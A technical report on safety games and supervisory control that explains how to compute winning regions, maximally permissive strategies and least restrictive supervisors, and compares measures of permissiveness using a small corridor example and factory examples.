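# Safety strategies in two-player games: choosing between robustness and permissiveness

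## The safety game and how it is solved

A safety game is a two-player game on a finite graph. The agent must keep the play out of a set of unsafe states forever, and the environment wins as soon as the play enters one. Computer scientists use these games to build controllers. The agent represents the controller and the environment represents everything the controller does not command, so a winning strategy for the agent is a control policy guaranteed to keep the system from failing, however the environment behaves.

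Finding a winning strategy for a safety game is easy by the standards of the field, but choosing among winning strategies is harder, because there are usually many and the game's rules rank them all equally. A designer may want the strategy that leaves the agent as much freedom as possible (permissiveness) or one that keeps it far from danger in case something goes wrong (robustness), and these goals can conflict.

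### The graph, the players and the corridor

*Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer, 2014) describes the game as the movement of a token on a graph. The graph has a set V of states, a set E of edges and a set U of unsafe states. Each state belongs to one of the two players, the agent or the environment. The token starts on an initial state, and whoever owns the state under the token moves it along an outgoing edge. This repeats forever, and the resulting infinite path is called a play. The agent wins the play v₀, v₁, v₂, … if no vᵢ is in U. Most authors require every state to have an outgoing edge, so that the player whose turn it is can always move.

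The rest of this report uses one small example. An agent stands in a corridor at position 1, 2, 3 or 4, and position 0 is a pit. On its turn, the agent plays L (one step down, towards the pit), S (stay) or R (one step up, but never beyond 4). The environment then either leaves the agent where it is or pushes it one step down. In the game's graph, state 3 means that the agent is at position 3 and moves next, while 3′ means that it is at position 3 and the environment moves next. From 3, S leads to 3′, L to 2′ and R to 4′. From 3′, the environment can move to 3 or 2. The unsafe states are 0 and 0′.

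The adversary in a safety game represents every possible behaviour of the environment, such as the wind or a pedestrian, and need not be hostile. Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis (1995), in *On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers for Timed Systems*, give the second player no separate move. Each command the controller issues has a set of possible consequences, and a good command has to work for all of them. Thomas (1995), in *On the synthesis of strategies in infinite games*, splits the step into two moves and calls the opponent the environment, or "disturbance". He gives the example of an operating system, which should keep working even in hostile surroundings. In both versions, the designer needs a list of what the environment can do, but no statistics about it. This makes the game pessimistic, because even if a push in the corridor came once in a million turns, the game would treat it exactly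 as if it could come every time.

### Strategies and the winning region

A strategy for the agent is a rule that picks a move whenever it is the agent's turn. The rule may depend on the whole history of the play. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, so a designer can write it as a table with one line for each agent state, or draw it by erasing all but one of the edges that leave each agent state. In the corridor, "always play R" is memoryless, while "play S, but play R if the environment pushed last time" needs memory.

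A strategy wins from a state if every play that starts there and follows the strategy avoids the unsafe states. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent has a winning strategy, with or without memory. Solving the game means computing this region and a strategy that wins from every state in it.

The winning region is generally smaller than the set of states not marked unsafe. A car one metre from a wall at full speed has not crashed yet, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. The algorithm has to find all such states.

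### Solving the game by deletion

The procedure works backwards from the unsafe states. In the form that Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, give it, it runs as follows:

1. Let W be the set of all states not marked unsafe.
2. Look in W for an agent state with no edge into W, or for an environment state with at least one edge out of W.
3. Delete any such state from W and go back to step 2. When none is left, stop.

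The states that remain in W form the winning region. An agent state stays in W if at least one of its edges leads to a state in W, because the agent can choose that edge. An environment state stays only if all of its edges lead to states in W, because the environment can choose any of them.

In the corridor, W starts as {1, 2, 3, 4, 1′, 2′, 3′, 4′}. The environment can push from 1′ to 0, so the procedure deletes 1′. State 1 stays because R leads to 2′, which is still in W, although L and S lead to 0′ and 1′, which are not. State 2′ stays because it leads only to 1 and 2, both in W. No other state meets the test for deletion, so the procedure stops. All four positions are winning when the agent is to move.

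A variant shows how deletions can spread. Suppose that R is broken and the agent has only L and S. State 1′ is deleted as before. State 1 is now deleted too, because its only edges lead to 0′ and 1′. Then 2′ is deleted because the environment can push the agent from there to 1, and 2 is deleted because its remaining edges lead to 1′ and 2′. In the same way, 3′, 3, 4′ and finally 4 are deleted, and no states remain. The agent loses from all four positions, even though none of them is in the pit, because the environment can push on every turn.

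Maler and colleagues write the same computation as an equation. For a set P of states, let π(P) be its controllable predecessors, the states from which the controller can force the system into P in one step:

π(P) = { q : some command σ has all its consequences at q inside P }

The algorithm starts from the set of all states, W₀, and repeats Wᵢ₊₁ = F ∩ π(Wᵢ), where F is the set of safe states, until the set no longer changes. Wᵢ holds the states from which the controller can keep the system in F for at least i steps. With R broken, and with the agent's move and the push counted as one step, the corridor gives W₁ = {1, 2, 3, 4}, W₂ = {2, 3, 4}, W₃ = {3, 4}, W₄ = {4} and W₅ = ∅. With R working, the set is {1, 2, 3, 4} from W₁ onward. A set that satisfies W = F ∩ π(W) is a fixed point, which is why the method is usually called a "fixed-point algorithm".

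### Why the procedure stops and why its answer is right

The procedure terminates because the graph is finite and every round deletes a state that never comes back, so there are at most |V| deletions.

The first half of the correctness proof shows that the agent wins from every state in W, the set of states that survive. When the procedure stops, every agent state in W has an edge into W, and no environment state in W has an edge out of it. An agent that starts in W and always picks an edge into W therefore never leaves, and it wins because W contains no unsafe state. Its choice depends only on the current state, so a memoryless strategy is enough.

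The deleted states can be numbered in the order of their deletion. From a deleted environment state, the environment has an edge to a state that was deleted earlier or is unsafe. From a deleted agent state, every edge leads to such a state. The environment can therefore make the numbers fall with each move, and since they cannot fall forever, the play reaches an unsafe state after finitely many moves. Thomas uses a ranking of this kind to describe the winning strategy in a reachability game, in which a player tries to reach a given set of states. The environment in a safety game is playing a reachability game with the unsafe states as its target. Geeraerts and colleagues call the states from which it succeeds the attractor of the unsafe states, and the winning region consists of all other states.

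This second half holds however the agent chooses its moves. An agent that remembers the entire play does no better from a deleted state than one that remembers nothing, and Maler and colleagues point out that even a controller with infinitely many internal states could not stay safe from there. So if the algorithm removes the initial state from W, no safe controller exists for that model, and the designer has to change the system or the specification.

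The order of the deletions, which step 2 leaves open, does not affect the result, and the reason gives another description of the winning region. Mnich, Röglin and Rösner (2015), in *New Deterministic Algorithms for Solving Parity Games*, call a set of states closed for a player if that player can always choose to remain in it and the opponent cannot leave it. Such a set is a trap for the opponent. Let C be any set that is closed for the agent and contains no unsafe state. The procedure never deletes a state of C. Just before the first such deletion, all of C would still be in W, so every agent state in C would have an edge into W and no environment state in C would have an edge out of W, and the procedure could not delete any of them. Every such set therefore survives, whatever the order of the deletions, and W is the largest of them.

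### What the computation costs

A program that rescans the whole graph after each deletion could make as many as |V| passes over |E| edges. Keeping a counter for each agent state, which starts at the number of edges leaving that state, avoids this. The program treats the unsafe states as the first deletions from W. When it deletes a state v, it visits only the edges that lead into v. If such an edge comes from an environment state, the program deletes that state too. If it comes from an agent state, the program lowers that state's counter by one and deletes the state when the counter reaches zero. The program handles each edge at most once, when it deletes the edge's target, so the total work is proportional to the size of the graph. *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) gives the bound as O(|V| + |E|) for both reachability and safety games.

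*Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) refines the count. The program needs to process only edges that end in the attractor, and it can delay setting up a state's counter until one of that state's successors joins the attractor. In the corridor, the agent has twelve moves and the environment, at positions 1′ to 4′, has eight. Only four of these twenty end in the attractor: the push from 1′ to 0, L and S at position 1, and L at position 2. The last three are exactly the actions that a safe agent must avoid, so the computation also produces the list of forbidden actions without extra work.

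Fijalkow (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Games on Graphs*, calls the linear-time algorithm for reachability games the most fundamental result in the book. "Linear" refers to the size of the graph, which can be enormous. A machine with thirty on-off switches has about a billion states. In the applications that Geeraerts and colleagues study, such as scheduling tasks on several processors, the graph is at least exponentially larger than the description of the problem. A strategy for such a graph is also hard to store, because a table with a line for every agent state will not fit into a small controller. Geeraerts and colleagues prove that finding a winning strategy defined on as few states as possible is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. They therefore use shortcuts that exploit similarities between states.

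### The largest winning strategy

So far, a strategy has given one move at each turn. A multi-strategy gives a non-empty set of moves, from which the agent may choose any. It wins if every play that stays within these sets is safe, whatever the agent and the environment do. Bernet and colleagues compare multi-strategies by the plays they allow. One subsumes another if, from every state, it allows all the plays that the other allows while winning. A winning multi-strategy that subsumes every winning strategy is maximally permissive.

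In a safety game it always exists, and the winning region hands it over directly. At each agent state in W, allow every move that leads to a state in W:

σ(v) = { v′ in W : there is an edge from v to v′ }

This multi-strategy wins because the play never leaves W. It is also the largest. If a multi-strategy allows even one move out of W, after any history, the environment can then force the play into an unsafe state, so the multi-strategy is not winning. Every play of every winning strategy therefore stays inside W, and σ allows all such plays. Uniqueness follows because two maximally permissive strategies must each allow all the plays of the other. They can differ only at states that no winning play visits.

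Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis on the safety and accountability of autonomous systems, cites Thomas for the fact that the maximally permissive strategy of a safety game is unique and memoryless. Thomas gives the step-by-step computation and the memoryless strategy of staying outside the opponent's attractor, but he sets aside strategies that allow several moves. Bernet and colleagues prove that "stay in W" subsumes every other winning strategy. They also show that this result holds for safety games but fails for most other objectives.

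The quickest way to find the allowed actions in the corridor is to check which ones keep the agent from ending up at 0 if the environment pushes.

| Agent's position | after L and a push | after S and a push | after R and a push | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | R |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | S, R |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | L, S, R |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | L, S, R |

At position 1, the action L drops the agent into the pit before any push. Nine of the twelve combinations of position and action are allowed. Choosing one allowed action per position gives 1 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 of the 81 possible memoryless strategies, and all 18 are safe from every position.

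Some games leave the designer no choice. Geeraerts and colleagues illustrate their method with a version of Nim in which two players take turns moving one or two balls from a heap of eight into an urn, and whoever moves the last ball loses. A player about to move can win unless the number of balls in the urn leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the winning strategy is to leave the opponent with such a number. With five balls in the urn, for example, the player should add two, because adding one lets the opponent win. At each winning position with balls still in the heap, exactly one move works, so the maximally permissive strategy allows only that move. Control problems are more often like the corridor, where the designer does have a choice.

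### Freedom or distance

The game itself does not settle that decision. An agent at position 2 can play S or R, and either move keeps it out of the pit forever if it continues sensibly. Any reason to prefer one must come from something the graph leaves out, and it leaves out two quite different things that are relevant here.

The corridor model records where the pit is but not the agent's task. Suppose the agent has to collect something at position 2. If it always plays R, it climbs to the top of the corridor and from then on moves only between 3 and 4, so it stays safe but cannot return to position 2. An agent with the full allowed set can play L at position 3 and reach the object. Whoever computes the safe strategy may not know the task, or may want to leave it to another component, such as a learning agent behind a shield that blocks only its unsafe actions. Forbidding a safe action can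 then hinder the task in a way the designer cannot see in the model. Bernet and colleagues make a related point about modular design. An engineer who later refines a controller can choose only among the behaviours it still permits. They add that a more permissive strategy copes better when some choices are temporarily unavailable, since it may allow another action. For example, if R jams for one turn at position 2, the agent can still safely play S.

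The other omission is any error in the model. Cano Córdoba notes that formal guarantees are only as good as the model behind them. Suppose the environment once pushes the agent down two steps where the model allows only one. An agent at position 2 that has played S falls into the pit. If it had played R, it would have been at position 3 when the push came, landed at 1, and climbed back up. Both actions were winning in the game, but they left the agent at different distances from danger. The winning condition ignores that distance because it only classifies states as safe or unsafe.

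Positions 3 and 4 are farther from the pit and also offer more actions, so distance and freedom do not conflict there. They conflict in the choice of actions. Full freedom at position 3 includes L, which can bring the agent to position 1, where only one safe action remains and a single jammed motor or unexpected shove is enough to lose. To keep the agent high in the corridor, the designer has to forbid L at some positions where the game allows it, which hinders an agent that has a task lower down. All nine allowed actions are safe in the model, so the designer needs another criterion for deciding which to keep.

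## Supervisory control from 1987: the least restrictive supervisor

One such criterion, which control engineers adopted in the 1980s, is that a controller should interfere with a system only as much as needed to meet its requirements. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, laid the foundations of supervisory control. The controller, called the supervisor, can forbid some of a system's actions but cannot perform any itself, much like a shield that only blocks. This suits systems that already run on their own, such as a production line.

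### Events and supervisors

A discrete event system changes state only when an event occurs, for example when a machine finishes a part. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes such a system by the set L of all finite strings of events that it can generate. A supervisor can disable controllable events, such as the start of a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown or the loss of a data packet. Formally, a supervisor is a function that maps each string in L to the set of events it enables next, which always includes every uncontrollable event.

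In *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (2016), Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues compare supervisors to parents, who can rule options out but cannot make things happen. If a supervisor enables two events, the theory does not model how the plant selects one.

In the corridor, L, S and R are controllable and the environment's moves are not. A supervisor that enables the nine allowed actions permits the same behavior as the maximally permissive strategy. But a supervisor may disable every action, whereas the agent in a safety game has to move. If R is broken, the agent loses the game from every position. A supervisor can still keep the agent out of the pit forever by disabling both L and S at position 4, because the environment moves only after the agent has acted.

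Ehlers and colleagues point out that this makes safety alone a trivial problem. The designer can test the supervisor that disables every controllable event, and if it is unsafe, so is every other supervisor. The interesting question is how much the system can still do under supervision.

### Controllable languages and the largest one

Suppose the designer has written down a set K of legal strings. Let pre(K) be the set of all prefixes of strings in K, and let Σᵤ be the set of uncontrollable events. K is controllable if

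pre(K)Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ pre(K)

In words, if the system has followed a legal string so far and an uncontrollable event can happen next, the string extended by that event must still be the beginning of a legal string. Ramadge and Wonham show that, for a non-empty K ⊆ L, a supervisor can restrict the system to exactly K if and only if K is controllable and contains all prefixes of its strings.

When K is not controllable, the designer has to settle for a controllable subset of it, and there is always a largest one. Take two controllable languages K₁ and K₂ and a prefix w of a string in their union. Then w is a prefix of a string in one of them, say K₁. If an uncontrollable event can follow w, the extended string is in pre(K₁), because K₁ is controllable, and so it is also in pre(K₁ ∪ K₂). The union is therefore controllable. The argument works for any number of languages, so the union of all controllable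 subsets of K is controllable, and it contains every other controllable subset. Engineers call it the supremal controllable sublanguage of K.

The argument takes the union of behaviours. Taking the union of the supervisors' instructions instead can allow behaviour that none of the supervisors allows alone. Ehlers and colleagues give the example of a plant that can produce event c₁ and then c₂, where c₂ must never occur. One supervisor always disables c₂. Another always disables c₁ and enables c₂, which is harmless because c₂ cannot happen before c₁. A supervisor that enables whatever either of them enables would allow c₁ and then c₂. The problem disappears if each supervisor disables all controllable events once the system has left the behaviour that supervisor allows.

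In *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, Wonham and Ramadge compute the largest controllable sublanguage of K as a fixed point, starting from K₀ = K. Each round removes every string with a prefix from which a single uncontrollable event can lead out of pre(Kⱼ). If automata with m and n states describe L and K, the process ends after at most mn rounds. On the combined automaton, this is the deletion procedure of the safety game, with uncontrollable events as the environment's moves.

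### A small factory

A two-machine version of the survey's factory example illustrates the method. A feeder takes a blank, works on it and drops it into a buffer with room for one part. A finisher takes the part from the buffer and completes it. The supervisor can stop either machine from starting, but not from finishing once it has started. The buffer must not overflow, and the finisher must not start when the buffer is empty.

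Each machine is idle or working and the buffer is empty or full, which gives eight states. In two of them, the feeder is working while the buffer is full. The feeder may finish at any moment and overflow the buffer, so the procedure deletes these two states and keeps the other six. The least restrictive supervisor prevents the feeder from starting when the buffer is full and the finisher from starting when the buffer is empty, and allows everything else.

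The supervisor must delete both states, even the one where the finisher is idle and could empty the buffer before the feeder is done. It can permit the finisher to start but cannot force it to, so the feeder may finish first. A controller that could force the finisher to start at once could keep that state. Researchers have extended the theory to such controllers, and *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) combines forcing with incomplete observation.

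Ramadge and Wonham's full example has two feeders, a third machine downstream, breakdowns and rules about the order of repairs. The plant has 27 states, and the least restrictive supervisor for a buffer that holds three parts has 96 states and 302 transitions. Several small supervisors running side by side permit exactly the same behaviour as this one. One of them tracks the number of empty buffer slots minus the number of feeders at work, and stops the feeders from starting when the difference reaches zero. This is the full-buffer rule from the two-machine version.

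### Being able to finish

A supervisor that stops the plant entirely is safe but useless. To exclude it, the designer marks the states that represent a completed task and adds the nonblocking requirement, which is that the supervised system can reach a marked state from every state it can reach. This requirement is still part of the standard definition. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025), for example, lists safety, controllability and nonblockingness as the properties of a synthesised supervisor.

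The requirement can change the result. Suppose two robots share a drill and a clamp, and each needs both tools for a job. Robot 1 picks up the drill first, and robot 2 picks up the clamp first. Each returns both tools when done. The supervisor can disable any pick-up, and neither robot may reach for a tool the other is holding. Only the state with both tools back in place is marked.

In one of the six safe states, robot 1 holds the drill, robot 2 holds the clamp, and neither can continue. If waiting counts as a move, this deadlock is a win in a safety game, because nothing unsafe ever happens. The nonblocking requirement removes this state, so once one robot has picked up a tool, the supervisor must stop the other from picking up its first.

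Deleting a blocking state can force the deletion of others. Suppose the supervisor cannot disable robot 2's first pick-up. Then an uncontrollable event can lead to the deadlock from the state where robot 1 holds only the drill, so that state must be deleted too. The state where robot 1 holds both tools must also be deleted, because robot 2 may reach for the clamp. Robot 1 then never starts a job, but the supervisor is still nonblocking because robot 2 can always finish and return the tools. Ehlers and colleagues mention an extension that would help here, which requires each of several sets of marked states to remain reachable.

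The algorithm has to alternate between the two kinds of deletion until neither applies. Ehlers and colleagues give its worst-case running time as O(n²m²) for a plant with n states and a specification with m, and O(nm) in special cases, such as when every cycle in the plant passes through a marked state. The best supervisor is still unique if any exists. The union argument for this still holds because every string in a union of nonblocking behaviours can be completed within the behaviour it came from.

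The least restrictive supervisor can still be strict. In another example from Ramadge and Wonham, a cat and a mouse move through a five-room maze with one-way doors, and the supervisor controls all the doors but one. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive supervisor allows only one animal to be away from its starting room at a time, and the mouse may enter only rooms from which it can get back.

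Supervisors that run side by side need an additional check, because two supervisors that are each nonblocking can still block the system together if one forbids what the other needs to complete its task.

### What carries over to games, and what does not

Ehlers and colleagues compare supervisory control with reactive synthesis, the branch of computer science that builds controllers by solving games. They first combine the plant with the specification, leaving only the nonblocking requirement. They then turn each plant state x into a game state where the controller chooses one of the controllable events possible at x or enables none of them. The environment replies by carrying out the chosen event or any uncontrollable event possible at x. A plant with n states and m controllable events becomes a game graph with n(m + 2) states. The least restrictive supervisor of the plant corresponds exactly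 to the maximally permissive strategy in this game, and both depend only on the current state.

Nonblocking is an unusual objective for a game, however, because a winning condition normally sorts individual plays into good and bad, and nonblocking cannot be expressed this way. A machine that can repeat a step forever or finish at any time is nonblocking, so the play that repeats forever would have to count as good. A machine that can only repeat the step has just that one play, so it would also count as nonblocking, but it is blocking. Nonblocking is therefore a property of the whole tree of possible plays. It keeps completion possible without guaranteeing it, so a supervised factory might always be able to finish a part and never do so.

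Reactive synthesis often demands the guarantee, and then a maximally permissive strategy may not exist. In an example from Ehlers and colleagues, a controller can move back and forth between two states or leave for a goal, which it must eventually reach. A strategy can allow any fixed number of round trips before the controller leaves. That number can always be raised, but with no limit the controller might never leave, so no strategy is maximally permissive. Bernet and colleagues found that the same problem arises for most objectives other than safety. Ehlers and colleagues leave open the general problem of deciding when a maximally permissive strategy exists and computing it.

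They also note the lack of case studies that model the same system in both frameworks. *Comparative Case Studies of Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control* (2019) presents two such studies, using the synthesis tools TuLiP and Supremica.

Some recent work applies the fixed-point method to finer comparisons of behaviour. *The Similarity Control Problem with Required Events* (2026) compares systems by simulation, a relation in which one automaton can match another move for move, and lets the designer mark some events as required. Whenever this problem has a solution, the largest fixed point yields a maximally permissive supervisor.

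### Events the supervisor cannot see

So far we have assumed that the supervisor sees every event. If some events are hidden, it must make the same decision after any two histories that look the same to it, and there may no longer be a single least restrictive supervisor.

A press stands behind a gate. The supervisor can lock the gate and can stop the press from starting. It detects when the press starts, but no sensor reports when the gate opens. Each event can happen at most once, and the press must never run with the gate open. The legal strings are therefore the empty string, "open" and "start".

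The supervisor can keep the gate locked and let the press start, or it can leave the gate unlocked and block the press. Both options are safe, and neither can allow more without becoming unsafe. To allow everything that either option allows, the supervisor would have to block the press only after the gate has opened, but it cannot observe the gate opening. The union of the two behaviours is controllable, but no supervisor with this information can produce it. Ramadge and Wonham report that some extensions of the model with communication delay also lack a unique least restrictive supervisor.

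To fix this, they consider only normal languages. If a normal language contains a string, it also contains every string of L that looks the same to the supervisor. Unions of normal languages are normal, so there is again a largest controllable normal language. In the press example, it contains only the empty string and "open", so the gate stays unlocked and the press never runs. The method gives a unique answer by discarding the other option, which a factory owner would probably have preferred.

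The alternative is to accept one of several maximal supervisors. *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (2025) does this for properties about what an observer can predict of a system's future. Its algorithm returns a supervisor that keeps the system live and enforces the property, and no other solution allows strictly more behaviour. The running time is exponential in both the size of the system and the prediction horizon.

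### When no supervisor is enough

Sometimes no supervisor meets the requirements. Ehlers and colleagues describe a plant that can only produce an uncontrollable event u, then a controllable event c, then u again. The task is complete after c, and the second u is illegal. If the supervisor enables c, the illegal u can follow. If it disables c, the plant gets stuck before completing the task.

When the agent cannot win the game, the designer can ask the other party for help. *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (Tumova and Dimarogonas, 2015) considers such games when the environment is a person who does not wish to cause harm. For example, a car cannot avoid a pedestrian who jumps in front of it. Telling pedestrians never to cross would solve the problem, but telling them not to cross when a car is close restricts them much less.

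An adviser α assigns to each environment state s a set α(s) of moves that the environment should not make. It is good if the agent can stay safe whenever the environment complies. Tumova and Dimarogonas measure how limiting a good adviser is by the long-run average number of forbidden moves per environment turn:

λ(α) = inf sup lim sup (1/n) · (|α(s₁)| + … + |α(sₙ)|)

Here s₁, s₂, … are the environment states along the play. The infimum is over the agent's winning strategies and the supremum over everything the environment may still do.

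The algorithm first finds the states from which the play must become unsafe even if both players cooperate. If the initial state is one of them, no advice can keep the play safe. Otherwise, the "nominal" adviser forbids every environment move into such a state. This ensures safety but may not be the least limiting advice. In one example, the environment can enter either of two loops, and the nominal adviser has to forbid one move on every round of the first loop and none in the second. Forbidding entry to the first loop adds a restriction at a state that the play passes only once, and lowers the average number of forbidden moves per round from 1 to 0.

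The algorithm finds the best adviser by trying every good adviser that includes the nominal restrictions. For each one, it solves a game in which the agent minimises the average. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of environment moves. Only the nominal restrictions are essential. If the person ignores any other restriction, the system can switch to a different adviser and remain safe.

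The average also ignores anything that happens only finitely often, so an adviser could forbid a great deal at the start without raising the average. Another limitation appears in the corridor with R broken, where the nominal adviser forbids only the push at position 1. From position 4, the environment can push the agent down to 1, and from then on one move is forbidden on every turn, so λ = 1. If the adviser also forbids the push at position 4, the agent plays S and stays there forever, again with one forbidden move per turn. No adviser can score below 1, because the agent cannot climb and the pushes have to stop somewhere. The two advisers are equally limiting by this measure, although one can leave the agent at the edge of the pit and the other keeps it at the top of the corridor.

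## Comparing and measuring permissiveness, from 2002

The long-run average rated the two corridor advisers as equal, which raises the wider question of how a designer should measure the restrictions a strategy places on the agent. One method compares the sets of plays that strategies allow, and another adds a penalty for every forbidden action. The two methods can rank the same strategies in opposite orders, and neither measures whether a forbidden action would have been useful.

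### Why only safety games have a largest winning strategy

Bernet and colleagues order multi-strategies by inclusion of the plays they allow, and they show that every safety game has a largest winning multi-strategy in this order. They also prove that only safety games have one, in the sense that if a game has a largest winning multi-strategy, the designer can relabel its states as safe or unsafe so that the same multi-strategy is the largest in the resulting safety game.

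Other games may have no largest winning strategy, because a strategy that allows every finite delay also allows an endless one, as with the controller that could make any number of round trips before leaving for its goal. The general proof is similar. Let W be the winning region of the game. If every infinite path inside W is a win, the agent only has to stay in W, and the game is a safety game. Otherwise, some infinite path P inside W is a loss. For each finite beginning of P, the agent has a winning strategy that follows that beginning for as long as the environment's moves allow, then plays to win from the position reached. A largest winning strategy would have to allow all these beginnings, and therefore P itself, which is a loss.

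### Turning a parity game into a safety game

Bernet and colleagues work with parity games, which can express a wide range of goals. Every state has a numerical priority, and the agent wins an infinite play if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For example, if one state has priority 1 and all others have priority 2, the agent wins if that state is visited only finitely often.

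Memoryless strategies are enough to win any parity game. A largest winning multi-strategy may not exist, so Bernet and colleagues look for a winning multi-strategy that allows every play of every memoryless winning strategy. They call such a multi-strategy permissive and prove that every parity game has one that needs only finite memory.

One of their examples has three states, all belonging to the agent. From A, the agent can move to B or C. From C, it must move to B, and from B it can stay or return to A. The agent may visit C only finitely often. One memoryless solution forbids the move from A to C, and another forbids the move from B to A. Allowing every move that either solution allows would let the agent circle through A, C and B forever. A permissive strategy for this game therefore needs some memory of the past, such as how often the agent has visited C.

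The general construction adds a counter for each odd priority p. The counter's limit is the number of states with priority p. The counters change as follows:

- A visit to a state with odd priority p adds one to that priority's counter and resets the counters of all larger priorities.
- A visit to a state with even priority resets the counters of all larger odd priorities.
- If a counter is already at its limit, the extra visit carries over to the next smaller odd priority, as on an odometer. If there is no smaller one, the counters overflow.

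Each state of the new game combines a state of the old game with the counter values, and the only unsafe outcome is a counter overflow. A play that never overflows wins the parity game, because in a losing play some odd priority recurs forever while no smaller priority does, and that priority's counter eventually overflows.

Conversely, the plays of a memoryless winning strategy never overflow. If such a play returned to a state of odd priority p without passing through a state of smaller even priority, that loop could repeat forever and the agent would lose. So the largest winning strategy of the new safety game, which the deletion procedure finds, allows all these plays.

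In the three-state example, the counter for priority 1 has a limit of one, so the agent may visit C once. A limit of five would also be safe and would allow more plays.

The safety game can be exponentially larger than the parity game, but the strategy has a compact description. Lower counter values never hurt the agent, so for each state the description only needs to list the highest values from which the agent can still win. For n states and d priorities, Bernet and colleagues compute these values in time O(n^(d/2+1)). In 2002, this matched the best known bound for just deciding who wins.

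*Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) describes a similar compromise for Muller games, where the winner depends on exactly which states are visited infinitely often. Under this compromise, a strategy may let the play go round a losing loop at most twice.

### Charging for forbidden actions

Inclusion cannot rank many pairs of strategies. For example, removing either L or S at position 3 from the nine safe actions in the corridor gives two different multi-strategies. Each allows plays that the other forbids, so neither is more permissive. A numerical measure can compare any two strategies.

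Brihaye and Goeminne (2023), in *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness*, trace penalties to a 2009 paper by Bouyer, Duflot, Markey and Renault. Every edge has a weight, and a multi-strategy pays that weight each time it forbids the edge. The 2009 paper deals with games in which the agent has to reach a target. In a game that never ends, the total penalty can grow without bound, so Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, use the long-run average instead:

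penalty(σ) = sup lim sup (1/n) · (p₁ + … + pₙ)

Here pᵢ is the total weight of the edges that the multi-strategy σ forbids at the i-th state of the play, and it is zero at environment states. The supremum is over all plays that σ allows. If any of these plays is a loss, the penalty is infinite.

An optimal multi-strategy always exists under this measure, even in games where no multi-strategy is largest by inclusion, but it may need infinite memory. In an example from Bouyer and colleagues, the agent has to leave a loop infinitely often, and forcing it to leave carries a penalty of 2. If the multi-strategy forbids the loop once every k moves, the average penalty is about 2/k. To bring the average down to zero, it has to wait longer each time before forbidding the loop, and finite memory can't keep track of ever longer waits.

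Bouyer and colleagues find the best multi-strategy by translating the problem into a mean-payoff game, in which one player maximises a long-run average reward and the other minimises it. At each of its states, the agent picks a set of moves to allow and receives a negative reward for the moves it leaves out. The opponent then picks one move from that set. The new game takes two steps for each step of the old one, so they double the penalties to keep the averages equal.

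An agent state with k moves has 2ᵏ − 1 possible sets of allowed moves, but the algorithm does not have to try them all. The opponent will pick the worst allowed move, so blocking moves is worth the penalty only if it removes the worst ones. The algorithm therefore sorts the moves from worst to best and considers only sets that leave out some number of the worst, possibly none. For a state with three moves, it checks three sets instead of seven.

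For a game with n states, m edges, d priorities and largest weight W, the running time is O(n^(d+3)·m·W). Deciding whether some multi-strategy has a penalty of at most x is in both NP and coNP, so yes and no answers both have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.

### The measures disagree in the corridor

Suppose every action in the corridor has weight 1. If each position counts once, the maximally permissive strategy forbids 3 of the 12 actions, while the strategy that always plays R forbids 8. The worst-case average is the same for every winning multi-strategy, including these two.

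To see why, suppose the environment pushes on every turn and the agent plays L or S whenever its multi-strategy allows. After a push, L and S leave the agent lower than before, and R never leaves it higher. The agent can therefore play L or S at most three times without falling into the pit, so a winning multi-strategy must eventually allow only R. From then on, the multi-strategy forbids two actions per round, the most it can forbid while leaving the agent a move. Every winning multi-strategy therefore has an average of exactly 2 per round, or 1 per step in the formula above, which also counts the environment's moves.

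This result assumes that the agent makes the worst allowed choices, because the penalty is a supremum over all allowed plays. With all nine safe actions available, an agent at position 3 could answer every push with R and stay there, where its strategy forbids nothing, but the supremum also covers plays in which the agent moves down to position 1.

The table adds the case in which the environment never pushes. Both averages are for the worst allowed play.

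| Multi-strategy | Actions forbidden, of 12 | Average per round if the environment can push | Average per round if it never pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine safe actions | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The nine without L at position 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| The nine without S at position 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Always R | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The two middle rows are identical, but the choice between their strategies would matter a lot to an agent that has to fetch the object at position 2. Without L at position 3, an agent that starts at 3 or 4 can reach the object only if the environment pushes it down, whereas without S at position 3, it can still play L. Inclusion does not rank these two strategies either.

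A designer could give L at position 3 a higher weight, but this requires knowing the task, and the designer may be using a permissive strategy because the task is unknown. The weight also stays the same after the agent has fetched the object, unless the designer changes the game's states to record the fetch.

The average can even rank a stricter strategy above the maximally permissive one, as with the two loops of Tumova and Dimarogonas, because forbidding entry to a loop carries a smaller penalty than forbidding an action on every round of it. Counting forbidden actions state by state reverses the ranking, but gives a state the agent may never visit the same weight as one it visits constantly.

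### Trading penalty against cost

Allowing more moves can also raise the cost of a task. Brihaye and Goeminne study games in which the agent has to reach a target, and every edge has a cost for using it and a penalty for forbidding it. A multi-strategy's score consists of its worst-case total cost and its worst-case total penalty, each added up until the agent reaches the target.

In their example, the lowest worst-case cost is 6, and the lowest penalty that achieves it is 12. Most of that penalty comes from forbidding one detour. A multi-strategy that allows the detour has a penalty of 2, but its worst-case cost is 16. Allowing every action would reduce the penalty to 0, but the agent could then enter a loop and never reach the target.

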